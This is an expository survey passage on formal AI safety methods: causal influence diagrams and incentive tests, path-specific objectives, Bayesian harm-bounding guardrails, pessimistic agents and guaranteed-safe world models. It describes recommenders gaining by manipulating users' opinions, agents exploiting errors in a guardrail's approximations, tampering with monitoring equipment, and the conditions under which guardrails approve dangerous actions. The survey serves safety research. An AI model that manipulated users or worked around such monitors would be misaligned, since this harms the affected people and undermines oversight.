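*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a graph from a model. The graph shows only which variables may affect which. A model adds each variable's possible values and a rule for how the variable depends on its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. In the 2021 version, each rule is a function of the parents and an independent random term. The decision node has no rule until the agent supplies one, which is its policy. Many models are compatible with a single graph, and the results below hold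 for all of them.

### Four incentives and their tests

The running example is a recommender that chooses posts for a user and earns a reward for clicks. The posts are the decision node and the clicks are the utility node. The three structure nodes are the user's original opinions, a model of those opinions that the system can consult, and her later opinions, after she has seen the posts. Her original opinions affect the model and her later opinions. An information link runs from the model to the posts. The posts affect her later opinions, and both affect the clicks.

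Everitt and colleagues define four concepts and give a graphical test for each:

| Concept | Question about a variable X | Graphical test |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Would the agent do better if it observed X before deciding? | After adding an information link from X, X is d-connected to a utility node downstream of the decision, given the decision and the agent's other observations |
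| Response incentive | Does every optimal policy respond to changes in X? | A directed path leads from X to the decision in the reduced graph |
| Value of control | Would the agent do better if it could also choose how X behaves? | A directed path leads from X to a utility node in the reduced graph |
| Instrumental control incentive | Does the agent's decision gain or lose utility through its effect on X? | A directed path leads from the decision through X to a utility node |

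Two variables are d-connected if information can flow along some path between them. If B lies on a path as A → B → C or A ← B → C, observing B blocks the path. If both arrows point into B, as in A → B ← C, the path is blocked unless we observe B or something downstream of it. For example, a burglary or an earthquake can set off an alarm. The two are normally unrelated, but once the alarm has rung, learning of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely.

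The reduced graph leaves out information links that cannot help the agent. The 2019 paper gives the example of a system that recommends a calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The system receives her step count and an estimate of her walking distance calculated from the step count alone. The step count is useful because it is evidence of physical activity, which affects fitness. The distance estimate adds no further information, so the reduced graph omits the link from the estimate to the recommendation.

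In the recommender's graph, the user's original opinions pass the tests for value of information and for a response incentive. Every node except the decision has value of control. Only her later opinions and the clicks pass the test for an instrumental control incentive, because the posts do not affect her original opinions.

The formal definition of an instrumental control incentive on X compares an optimal policy's expected utility with its expected utility if X took the value it would have had under some other decision. In the second case, the policy's actual decision still determines everything else. The incentive exists if, in some situation the agent can face, the two expected utilities differ for every optimal policy.

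All four tests are sound and complete. Soundness means that if a test finds no incentive, no model compatible with the graph contains one. Completeness means that if a test finds an incentive, at least one compatible model contains it, so no test that uses only the graph could rule out more. A positive result therefore shows only that an incentive is possible. A negative result is stronger because it holds for every compatible model, and it is the kind a designer would cite as evidence of safety.

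The soundness proof for instrumental control incentives is short. If no directed path leads from the decision through X to a utility node, then either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect utility. In both cases, changing the decision's effect on X does not change utility. The first step relies on the graph being correct, because it depends on the inference from a missing path that one variable cannot affect another.

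### Deleting an arrow

Suppose the recommender's user starts with moderate opinions and clicks on 30 per cent of neutral posts and 20 per cent of extreme ones. A run of extreme posts has a 50 per cent chance of making her opinions extreme. If that happens, she clicks on 60 per cent of extreme posts and 20 per cent of neutral ones. Neutral posts do not change her opinions.

A neutral post earns 0.30 clicks on average. An extreme post earns 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.40, so the optimal policy is to show extreme posts. If her opinions stayed as neutral posts would have left them, extreme posts would earn only 0.20. Because 0.40 differs from 0.20, the system has an instrumental control incentive on her opinions. The same conclusion follows from the graph, where a path leads from posts through later opinions to clicks.

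Suppose the analyst leaves out the arrow from posts to later opinions. The only remaining path from posts to clicks is the direct arrow, so the test detects no instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. The real recommender still gets the most reward by making her opinions extreme. The theorem remains true, but it covers only the models compatible with the analyst's graph, and the real situation is not one of them. Those models are the analyst's hypothesis class, and the missing arrow makes it misspecified.

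An analyst could not detect the error from data on posts and clicks alone. They would find that extreme posts get more clicks and could attribute the whole difference to the direct arrow from posts to clicks. A randomised trial that also surveyed users' opinions would reveal the error, but someone would first have to suspect that posts change opinions.

An unnecessary arrow does less harm than a missing one. An arrow means only that one variable may depend on another, and a compatible model can make the dependence zero. If a graph has an unnecessary arrow between two structure nodes, the true model is still compatible with it, so any negative result remains valid. However, unnecessary arrows produce more false alarms. If the analyst draws every arrow that the order of events allows, the test finds a possible control incentive on every variable between the decision and the utility.

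Information links are an exception, because an optimal agent uses whatever it observes. If an analyst wrongly adds a link from physical activity to the calorie recommendation, the test classifies the step count as worthless, when it is actually the system's only useful evidence.

### An optimal policy is not a trained system

An error in a CID changes only what the analyst concludes, whereas an error in an assistance game's model changes what the robot does. Like Carey and Everitt's conditions for shutdown, the incentive tests concern policies that are optimal in a model. A training process that favours whatever gets clicks is enough to give the recommender an incentive to change opinions, even if it doesn't represent opinions or have beliefs about them.

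A correct graph can still give a poor prediction of a trained system. A recommender that never tried a long run of extreme posts during training would not discover that they earn 0.40, so it might show neutral posts despite the incentive. A recommender can also change opinions without an incentive to do so. Everitt and colleagues point out that instrumental control incentives do not cover side effects. If extreme posts earned the most clicks even from users whose opinions never changed, an optimal policy would show these posts to everyone, and some users would become extreme as a result.

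### Arrows that a designer controls

Everitt and colleagues admit that "the causal relationships between variables must be known" for their results to apply. They note that this is a problem for causal models in general, but say it is less serious when designing incentives, because the causal relationships often follow directly from the designer's choices about the agent and its objective.

This defence works well for their own redesign of the recommender. They propose rewarding it for predicted clicks instead of actual ones, with the predictions coming from a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The posts still affect her later opinions, but those opinions no longer affect the reward. The designer doesn't need to know how posts affect opinions, because the designer controls the arrow from opinions to reward and can remove it.

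Everitt and colleagues add the condition that the predictions must be about the original user and exclude the effect of earlier posts on her opinions. They suggest training the click model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it alone. In the example above, such a model would predict 0.20 for an extreme post and 0.30 for a neutral one, so the recommender would choose neutral posts. A model trained on past users who had seen long runs of extreme posts would predict 0.40 for the extreme post.

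*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) shows that the redesigned graph is the same in both cases. The paper adds a second node for each variable's mechanism, the rule by which the variable depends on its parents. If the click model comes from past user data, a change in how users react to posts changes the data, then the click model, and then the recommender's policy. The recommender therefore adapts to the way it influences people, which no path in the ordinary graph shows. Kenton and colleagues interpret this adaptation as goal-directed influence.

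They write that the example "casts doubt on the reliability of graphical incentive analysis", and they propose trusting the analysis only when no mechanism responds to another, apart from the agents' own decision rules. They think this condition is often reasonable, since causal modellers commonly assume independent mechanisms. But even though the designer controlled the click model, its meaning still depended on users' behaviour.

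Even a designer who knows every line of a system's code can draw a misleading graph of it. Kenton and colleagues discuss an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, in which a critic estimates the reward of each action and an actor uses those estimates to choose actions. They credit the problem to Paul Christiano, who questioned the reliability of CIDs in private communication. An analyst might reasonably treat the critic as the only agent, with accurate estimates as its goal. In that graph, neither the state of the world nor the reward lies on a path from the critic's decision to its utility, so the test finds no incentive to influence them. But the system as a whole does try to influence both. A cruder graph, with a single agent whose action affects the state and then the reward, correctly shows these incentives.

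The defence offers little to people outside the system. In another example from Everitt and colleagues, a university predicts applicants' grades from their high school and gender. Race affects which high school a student attends, which affects the quality of her education and so her grade. Gender affects none of these. The test therefore shows a response incentive on race but not on gender. Removing the high school from the inputs removes the incentive on race.

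The university controls the inputs but not what determines grades. If gender also affected which courses students took, and some courses gave lower grades, the predictor would have an incentive to use gender, and the original graph would not show this. Everitt and colleagues themselves mention that unexpected correlations can give a predictor indirect access to race. Similarly, a recommender's designers decide what the reward depends on, but they have to find out how users react to posts.

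### Path-specific objectives

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) use the graph to train the agent as well as to analyse it. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and a deliberate attempt to influence it can easily do harm. A person's political opinions are an example. Designers may not want to decide which opinions a recommender should encourage, so Farquhar and colleagues try to remove its incentive to influence opinions at all.

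Their method scores an action only by its effects along paths that avoid the delicate state:

1. Choose a default action or policy, such as showing neutral posts.
2. Estimate how the delicate state would develop under that default.
3. Score each possible action by the reward it would earn if the delicate state developed in that way and everything else responded to the action.

In the recommender example, the user's opinions stay moderate under the default. Neutral posts score 0.30 and extreme posts score 0.20, so the agent shows neutral posts. The objective doesn't count the extra clicks from changing her opinions. Training on this objective is equivalent to finding an optimal policy for a graph without the arrows that lead from the action to the delicate state. Farquhar and colleagues apply the earlier soundness theorem to this smaller graph and conclude that the agent has no instrumental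 control incentive on the delicate state.

An agent with a path-specific objective can still take account of the delicate state. In a small test environment, a person blocks a short path to an ice cream that is worth 10 if the agent arrives before it melts. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long path for a reward of 1, but if the person is already in the river, it takes the short one.

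The graph now determines the reward, so mistakes in it change the agent's behaviour, as they would in an assistance game. Suppose extreme posts raise clicks by making users anxious, but the designer's graph holds only political opinions fixed and has no node for anxiety. If the designer estimates click rates from real users, extreme posts score 0.40 again, and training rewards the agent for making people anxious.

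The estimate of the default can also be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues note that even a poor estimate removes the incentive, provided it does not depend on the agent's action. But suppose the designer wrongly assumes that the user would have developed extreme opinions on her own. Extreme posts then score 0.60 and neutral posts 0.20, so the agent shows extreme posts. Changing her opinions does not raise the agent's score, but the posts still have an even chance of changing them.

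Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments can measure these path-specific effects only over a single time step. Suppose today's posts affect how often a user visits, and her visits affect both tomorrow's clicks and her opinions. The objective counts the clicks she would make if the chosen posts determined her visits, but assumes her opinions develop as if the default posts had determined them. In a real trial, only one set of posts can determine her visits, so no trial produces this combination. The designer can calculate the result in a simulation or make further assumptions about the world, but both approaches depend on a model that experiments can only partly check.

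Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a simulated recommender with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Three ways of estimating the default all reduced the drift in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But recommending articles at random also caused some drift, because the simulation made users more interested in whatever they saw. Removing the incentive does not make a system safe if ordinary behaviour also does harm, so the method also requires what they call stability: the delicate state must be unlikely to suffer from unintended side effects. The experiment could not test whether the graph of users was right, since the simulation generated its users from that graph. One limitation they list is the difficulty of finding the graph and choosing its nodes when "it is unclear how to carve up reality".

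### Finding the graph by experiment

Kenton and colleagues also give a way to obtain the graph from experiments, including which nodes are decisions and which are utilities. They count a system as an agent if it would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects.

In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three icy squares and can go left or right. It slips in the opposite direction a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter changes the probability of cheese on the right to 0.1 and gives the mouse time to learn this, it starts going left. The mouse's decision rule responds to a change in the mechanism that places the cheese, and this is evidence that the mouse is an agent.

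The algorithm holds every variable and mechanism fixed except two, changes one of them, and draws an arrow if the other responds. Further experiments separate goals from means. If the experimenter makes the mouse's position irrelevant to getting cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so position is a means to something else. Getting the cheese affects nothing else in the model, so there is no such link to cut, and the algorithm labels the cheese as the utility.

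Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct graph under five assumptions:

- Each agent's decisions and utilities form a connected group, separate from those of other agents.
- Agents respond optimally to every intervention on a mechanism, so they must know about it.
- An agent with several equally good decision rules always chooses between them in the same way.
- Only agents' decision rules adapt for the sake of something downstream.
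- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way.

These conditions may be achievable in a software simulation, where experiments are easy to run. For a real recommender, meeting the last condition would require the experimenter to change how people form opinions. Assistance games violate the first condition because the human and the robot share a utility. Kenton and colleagues show that their algorithm then assigns all the decisions to a single agent.

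The procedure also starts from a given list of variables, and its output depends on that list. If the list omits the real utility, the algorithm labels that utility's parents as utilities. Suppose a recommender maximises advertising revenue, which depends on clicks. Without a node for revenue, the algorithm would identify clicks as the goal. Kenton and colleagues give advice on choosing variables, such as making sure that somebody can measure and change each one, but no algorithm for choosing them.

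*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises the procedure for not defining what makes a variable a mechanism. An analyst can write essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and the algorithm finds an agent in only one version. The paper also describes the algorithm as theoretical rather than practical.

### Extracting a causal model from a robust agent

One could also get the causal model from the agent. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that does well under a sufficiently large set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of it. More precisely, anyone who knows how the agent would act under each change can reconstruct the model.

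The proof uses the points where the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent earns 1 for correctly predicting whether a patient has a symptom. The experimenter tells it that the patient gets a treatment with probability q and otherwise gets a drug that always removes the symptom. If treated patients have the symptom at an unknown rate r, the chance of the symptom is qr. The best prediction switches from no to yes when qr passes one half, so a switch at q = 0.625 implies that r = 0.8. Similar questions about untreated patients give the rate without treatment. If the two rates differ, the treatment affects the symptom.

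For optimal agents, Richens and Everitt recover the graph and all the probabilities for variables upstream of the utility. If the agent's regret is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities are small, although weak causal links may be missing. An agent with a badly wrong causal model therefore cannot do well under all these changes, unless the decision problem is one of the rare exceptions to the theorem. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

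The theorem assumes several things:

- The agent has low regret under every mixture of local interventions, which change a variable without looking at the values of the others, and the agent knows which change has occurred.
- The list of variables includes every common cause of the variables on it, although the agent need not observe them all.
- The person extracting the model knows the utility function.
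- The best decision depends on how the environment's variables are distributed.
- The agent's decision does not affect its utility by changing the environment.

Even then, the theorem holds for almost all decision problems and excludes a few with finely tuned probabilities.

The last assumption on the list excludes the recommender, since its posts affect clicks partly by changing the user's opinions. It also excludes every instrumental control incentive on a structure node, because such an incentive requires a path from the decision through the environment to the utility. Richens and Everitt say the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs and expect others can remove it. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*. Mediation is the term for effects of this kind, so judging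 by its title, the later paper appears to provide the extension that the recommender would need.

Richens and Everitt suggest that their result could make causal safety methods more practical, because people could extract the causal model from a capable agent instead of working it out themselves. But relying on the guarantee requires evidence that the agent has low regret under interventions on every relevant variable. Establishing this in advance requires knowing how well the best policy does in the true environment, which takes much of the knowledge that the extraction is supposed to provide. An agent that performs well in ordinary use but has never faced such interventions may have a wrong causal model.

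### World models in agents with many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for an agent that can pursue many goals in one environment. Here the agent's actions do affect the environment, as in the recommender case. The model they recover is the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action.

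The algorithm gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observes which one it pursues. For example, one goal might be that a particular transition happens at most k times in n attempts, and the other that it happens more than k times. A competent agent chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve. The value of k at which its choice changes shows roughly how often the transition happens.

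Suppose the agent's chance of achieving any goal with up to n steps in sequence is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then the error in the estimate of P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a transition with probability 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.24 when n is 11 and about 0.07 when n is 101. Even an agent that usually fails must contain an accurate model if it meets this condition for long enough sequences. But the bound is weak for rare events: for a transition with probability 0.001, with the same δ and n = 101, the error can be as large as 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents need not learn some low-probability transitions, which could include rare disasters.

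Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not have learned any transition probabilities. Their result for longer goals assumes that the environment has fixed transition probabilities and finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and that the agent observes the whole state. The theorem does not cover a recommender, because a recommender does not observe its users' opinions directly and a user may never return to her original opinions.

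The competence assumption seems less restrictive in practice. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes the worst-case bound uninformative. The algorithm still recovered the transition function with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to achieve longer sequences of goals. This evidence comes from a small, randomly generated environment that met the other assumptions.

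A transition function is also less informative than a causal graph. If two variables change in the same time step, the transition probabilities usually do not show which one affects the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment. Their theorem shows only that the agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model. They make no claim about what the agent knows or how it uses the model.

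In one variant, the agent does well by the standards of its own world model, which may be wrong. The same algorithm then recovers that model. The recovered model might be more useful to a safety analyst than a true one, because it would help explain what the agent is trying to do. But an analyst could not tell from the agent's choices alone whether the recovered model described the world correctly.

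*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) continues this line of work with theorems about decisions under uncertainty, which its subtitle calls selection theorems. Both earlier methods require someone to supply the variables before extraction can begin. The 2024 method needs a list of variables to intervene on, and the 2025 method needs a set of states in which to express the goals. If users' opinions are not among the variables supplied, neither method covers them.

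## Bayesian bounds on harm that need the true theory in the prior

A system that cannot be sure of any one model of the world could keep many models and act on the most alarming of those that still fit the data. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use this idea in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* to design a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI agent proposes and blocks the ones that are too risky. The guardrail keeps a posterior over theories, each of which gives probabilities for the observations and for harm, a yes-or-no event that may follow from an action. Since nobody knows which theory is true, the true probability of harm is also unknown, and Bengio and colleagues look for an upper bound on it that a program could compute from the posterior.

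They compare the theories to a committee of wise people whose views all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could miss a danger that only this member foresees, whereas the committee's highest estimate of harm is never below the correct one. If no member has the correct theory, the highest estimate may be too low.

### Independent data

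The first bound assumes that the observations are independent draws from the true theory. It also assumes that the theories form a finite or countable list, that no two of them make the same predictions about the observations, and that the true theory has positive prior probability. Each theory has a posterior weight w and gives the proposed action a probability of harm p, which is p\* for the true theory. The bound uses the theory c with the largest product w × p, which is both plausible and predicts likely harm. After some finite number of observations, c's probability of harm, p_c, is always at least p\*.

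The proof has three steps:

1. A theorem by the mathematician J. L. Doob shows that the posterior converges to certainty in the true theory, except for a set of possible true theories whose total prior probability is zero. On a countable list, a theory with positive prior probability cannot belong to that set.
2. The true theory therefore eventually has more posterior weight than any other.
3. Because c has the largest product, w_c p_c ≥ w\*p\*. Because w\* ≥ w_c, it follows that p_c ≥ p\*.

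The first step requires realizability. Bengio and colleagues show this with the example of a fair coin and a prior that leaves out its true bias. Even when the posterior does settle on the closest theory in the class, the third step bounds only the probability of harm under that theory, and the true probability can be much higher.

### Dependent data

An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so its data are rarely independent. For data that are not independent, Bengio and colleagues prove that the true theory's posterior probability is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior probability, w₀.

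Suppose the true theory gives the next observation z probability t(z), and the average forecast over all theories, weighted by the posterior, gives it m(z). Bayes's rule multiplies the true theory's posterior weight w\* by t(z)/m(z), so it multiplies 1/w\* by m(z)/t(z). When z is drawn from t, the average of m(z)/t(z) is at most the sum of m(z) over all z, which is 1, so 1/w\* does not rise on average. Since 1/w\* is also non-negative and starts at 1/w₀, where w₀ is the true theory's prior weight, Ville's inequality implies that it has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/(δw₀). Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, w\* never falls below δw₀.

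The guardrail uses this floor to decide which theories to consult. It ranks them by posterior weight and keeps each theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the sum of its own weight and the weights of all theories ranked above it. If α is below δw₀, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always among those kept, so the highest estimate of harm among them is never below the true probability of harm.

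The argument assumes that the true theory generates the observations and that it is on the list with a positive prior probability, w₀. If w₀ is zero, no positive α is small enough. Even when w₀ is positive, a designer who doesn't know which theory is true may not know how small α has to be. With δ at 1 per cent and w₀ at one in a million, α must be below one in a hundred million.

### Three theories about a tank

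Suppose an agent runs a pressure tank with a warning light and considers three theories about the tank's condition:

| Theory | Days on which the light comes on | Chance that raising the pressure bursts the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 10% | 1% |
| Cracked | 30% | 40% |
| Corroded | 80% | 90% |

The tank is in fact cracked, and the guardrail blocks any action with an estimated risk above 5 per cent. Over 100 days, the light comes on 30 times.

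If each theory starts with a probability of one third, the data favour "cracked" over "sound" by nearly 5 million to 1 and over "corroded" by far more. The theory with the largest product is "cracked", so the limit for independent data is 40 per cent, which is correct. With δ at 1 per cent, α must be below 1/300. At α = 0.003 the guardrail keeps only the true theory, so the bound for dependent data is also 40 per cent. The guardrail blocks the action with either bound.

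Now suppose the prior gives "cracked" zero probability and is split equally between the other two theories. Before any data arrive, "corroded" has the larger product, so the guardrail estimates a 90 per cent risk and blocks the action. But the light comes on much less often than it would if the tank were corroded. In a typical run, "sound" has the larger product after about 11 days, and after 100 days it is ahead of "corroded" by about 4 × 10¹⁸ to 1. The guardrail now estimates a 1 per cent risk and approves an action that has a 40 per cent chance of bursting the tank. Consulting every theory above α = 0.003 gives the same answer, because only "sound" remains.

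The class contained a theory even more alarming than the truth, but the data ruled it out. Taking the highest estimate helps only while some alarming theory predicts the observations about as well as the best theory does.

Caution helps when the true theory is in the prior but the data cannot single it out. Bengio and colleagues compare two theories. In the first, the harm variable records real harm, and in the second, it records whatever the monitoring equipment reports. While the equipment works, both theories make the same predictions, and with a small enough α the guardrail very probably keeps both. If the first theory counts tampering with the equipment as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. If the equipment fails, the observations no longer come from the first theory, so its weight tends to fall.

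### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm had a random subset of ten possible features, and its average payout was the number of its features that also appeared on a hidden list. The agent knew every arm's features and initially considered all 1,024 possible lists equally likely. An episode lasted up to 25 turns, but the machine exploded if a payout exceeded a threshold set near the expected average payout of the best arm, so the arms that paid best were also the most dangerous.

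The experiment ran 10,000 episodes with each of several guardrails and showed a steep trade-off between safety and reward. With α close to 0, the guardrail based on the bound for dependent data blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked little, and the machine often exploded. At values in between, it performed about as well as a simpler guardrail that averages the theories' estimates of harm. The guardrail for independent data was also very conservative, although its assumptions of independent data and distinct theories both failed in this experiment.

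One guardrail, included for comparison, was given the true list. It allowed almost no explosions at strict thresholds but many when the threshold permitted actions with up to a 10 per cent risk, because the risk accumulates over repeated actions. Twenty-five actions at 10 per cent each give about a 93 per cent chance of at least one explosion.

The true list had a prior probability of about 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees nothing for α above about 0.001. At larger values of α, the guardrail still overestimated harm more often than the theorem requires, but mostly for the less dangerous actions. It usually underestimated harm for actions whose true risk was 50 per cent. The experiment did not test what happens when the prior omits the true theory, because the simulation drew every true list from the agent's prior.

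Bengio and colleagues list several obstacles to turning their bounds into a working guardrail. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions, so the guardrail may be too cautious to be useful. Computing the posterior and searching it for a cautious theory are both hard. If a neural network approximates the answer, the agent may learn to exploit its errors. A complete theory of the evidence will also usually be too large to work with, they say, and they suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations. Such bounds might remove the need for a prior that gives positive weight to one complete and correct model, but the paper does not derive any.

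### An agent that expects the worst of anything new

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, had earlier built caution into the agent itself. Their agent ranks its world models by posterior weight and takes them in order until their combined weight exceeds a threshold β. It then follows the policy whose worst-case reward across these models is highest. The agent can also let a mentor, such as a human, act in its place. It is more likely to do so when it thinks the mentor might earn much more reward, and it always does so when every policy has a worst-case reward of zero.

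Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before, and nobody has to tell the agent which events would be bad. For each event in a broad class, the agent's models include a twin of the true world that behaves identically until the event occurs and then gives zero reward forever. Until then, the observations cannot separate the twin from the true world, so its posterior weight stays at a fixed fraction k of the true model's. If β is close enough to 1, the agent keeps considering the twin. It therefore avoids causing the event or leaves the decision to the mentor. The probability that it never causes the event for the first time by its own choice is at least

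1 − (1 − β)/(k w₀),

where w₀ is again the true model's prior probability. The w₀ comes from the same floor on the posterior that Bengio and colleagues use. If w₀ is one in a million and k is one in a thousand, a 99 per cent guarantee requires 1 − β to be at most 10⁻¹¹. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could act for an initial period, after which the posterior, with much more weight on the truth, would serve as the new prior.

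They assume that the class contains both the true environment and the twins. For the safety theorem, the class consists of all worlds that a program can simulate within chosen limits on time and memory, and a program within related limits must be able to recognise the event from the agent's history and next action. Their other main result, that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, also requires a second class to contain the mentor's actual policy. They say the class of all computable worlds is large enough to make it innocuous to assume that the true environment is included, but concede that they cannot ensure the posterior is tractable to compute.

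In a finite class, the twins give some protection even if the class doesn't include the true model. At least one of the n models always has at least 1/n of the posterior, and its twin's weight is a fixed fraction of its own until the event happens. An agent with β close enough to 1 therefore always considers some twin. In an infinite class, the posterior can spread over more and more models, and the proof needs the true model because only its weight has a guaranteed positive lower bound.

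Suppose the tank's class again omits "cracked", but "sound" and "corroded" each have a twin that predicts raising the pressure will end all reward. Each twin starts with a hundredth of the weight of the original. After 100 days, the twin of "sound" still has about 1 per cent of the posterior. An agent with β = 0.995 considers this twin, so it leaves the pressure alone or asks the mentor, while the guardrail would have approved raising the pressure. But if the mentor raises the pressure once and the tank holds, as it does 60 per cent of the time, the twin's prediction has failed. In this small class, no plausible model then gives the agent a reason not to raise the pressure again.

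### Where an accurate world model could come from

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes requiring developers of dangerous systems to give quantitative safety guarantees. In this scheme, a verifier proves that a system meets a safety specification relative to a world model, which must cover every future effect of the system that matters to the specification. If the world model omits such an effect, the system can be unsafe even if the proof is valid.

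Dalrymple and colleagues suggest several ways to build the world model. Engineers can write one by hand where they know or control the environment, as they do for aircraft controllers. Language models could write models as programs for experts to audit, or a neural network could learn an approximate posterior over theories. The most ambitious option is to prove that a model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. A developer could also do without a world model by proving a specification for all possible worlds, which removes the correct-model assumption. Dalrymple and colleagues do not expect such rigour for social phenomena, however.

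People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate, so they would have the world model specify a set of possible behaviours for each person and the verifier check them all. The set must still include what people do, but this is a weaker requirement than predicting it. Infra-Bayesianism uses sets in its hypotheses in a similar way.

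They give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately. The first is that a guarantee can allow for error in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is safe in the model is safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only 37 per cent, and the value of ε needs a justification from outside the model.

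Their second reply is that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. However, a plan needs an accurate model only of what it depends on, while a guarantee also has to cover side effects. Their third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. Explicit assumptions are easier to check, but stating them does not make them more likely to be true.

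*AI and World Models* (2026) argues that developers should build world models with symbolic methods or established software engineering, because nobody can prove the necessary properties of a neural network. It also says the models should cover the social and mental worlds, where Dalrymple and colleagues think accuracy and interpretability may conflict. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone cannot show that a world model is safe, since errors can also enter through observation, memory, planning and later updates.

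### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) develop the learned posterior into a proposal called Scientist AI. The system would explain data and answer questions without pursuing goals, and one use would be as a guardrail for AI agents. One component generates causal theories in proportion to their posterior probability, and another averages over these theories to estimate the probability of an answer. If two theories explain the data equally well and only one predicts harm, the system averages their estimates instead of arbitrarily picking one theory.

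To make the class of theories broad enough, the 2025 paper sets no limit on their length. Its prior favours short theories but in principle gives positive probability to any theory that the chosen language can express. The paper leaves open which language to use and whether Bayesian methods are neutral enough about that choice.

In practice, the system also has to find the true theory. The network that proposes theories learns from the scores of those it has tried. Bengio and colleagues compare this search to that of a visually impaired person looking for mountains with only an altimeter. Unless the person visits every spot, "there is never any guarantee that they will find all of them". If the network never proposes the true theory, the guardrail will behave as though that theory had a prior probability of zero. Bengio and colleagues would supply all existing human theories as candidates,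 so that the system at least does not miss the true theory if scientists have already proposed it.

They also claim that, unlike current systems, Scientist AI would become more trustworthy with more computing power, because its training has a single best solution. That solution is the exact Bayesian posterior for the chosen prior and data. In the tank example without "cracked", using the exact posterior means approving the dangerous action, and more computing power would only make the calculation of that posterior more precise.

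With limited computing power, the system can undervalue a true theory even after finding it. The 2025 paper explains that the network will tend to underestimate how well a theory fits the data if the theory's predictions take a lot of computation. For large molecules, the approximate posterior would therefore favour the rules of chemistry over the equations of quantum physics, although the rules of chemistry are less accurate and apply only within a limited domain. Favouring them is a sensible way to save computation within that domain, but a guardrail also has to evaluate actions that lead outside it.

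## When a learner's own data confirm a wrong model

An agent that acts on a wrong model learns from data that its own choices helped produce. Economists have a theory of what behaviour can last in such an agent. The theory assumes Bayesian updating and rational choice, but does not assume realizability.

The central concept comes from Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk–Nash Equilibrium*. They adapt Berk's theorem to data that depend on the agent's actions. Let σ(a) be the share of the time that the agent takes action a in the long run. Let Q(·|a) be the true distribution of outcomes after a, and let Q_θ(·|a) be the distribution that hypothesis θ predicts. The misfit of θ is

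K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(a) · KL(Q(·|a) ‖ Q_θ(·|a)), summed over all actions a.

The shares σ form a Berk-Nash equilibrium if some belief meets two conditions:

1. Every action that the agent keeps taking is optimal under the belief.
2. The belief gives weight only to hypotheses with the smallest misfit K(σ, θ) in the class.

A Nash equilibrium has the same first condition but replaces the second with the requirement that beliefs be correct. Esponda and Pouzo prove that, under mild conditions on the players' models, every game with finitely many actions and outcomes has a Berk-Nash equilibrium. They also prove that if behaviour settles down, it settles on one of these equilibria, though it may never settle down.

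### A seller with the wrong slope

Suppose a shop sells an average of 42 − 4p units a day at a price of p dollars, with random noise, and the goods cost nothing to make. Average revenue is highest at a price of $5.25, where the shop sells 21 units and takes in $110.25 a day. The owner knows that demand is a straight line, but she is certain that each $1 increase in price loses her 2 sales a day, when it actually loses her 4. She therefore considers only lines of the form a − 2p and estimates the intercept a from her sales.

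If she charges p, the best-fitting line has a = 42 − 2p. Given a, she thinks the best price is a/4. Her data therefore give her no reason to change her price when p = (42 − 2p)/4, which gives p = 7. At that price she sells 14 units a day on average, exactly as her line 28 − 2p predicts, and earns $98. Her regret is $12.25 a day, or 11 per cent of what she could earn.

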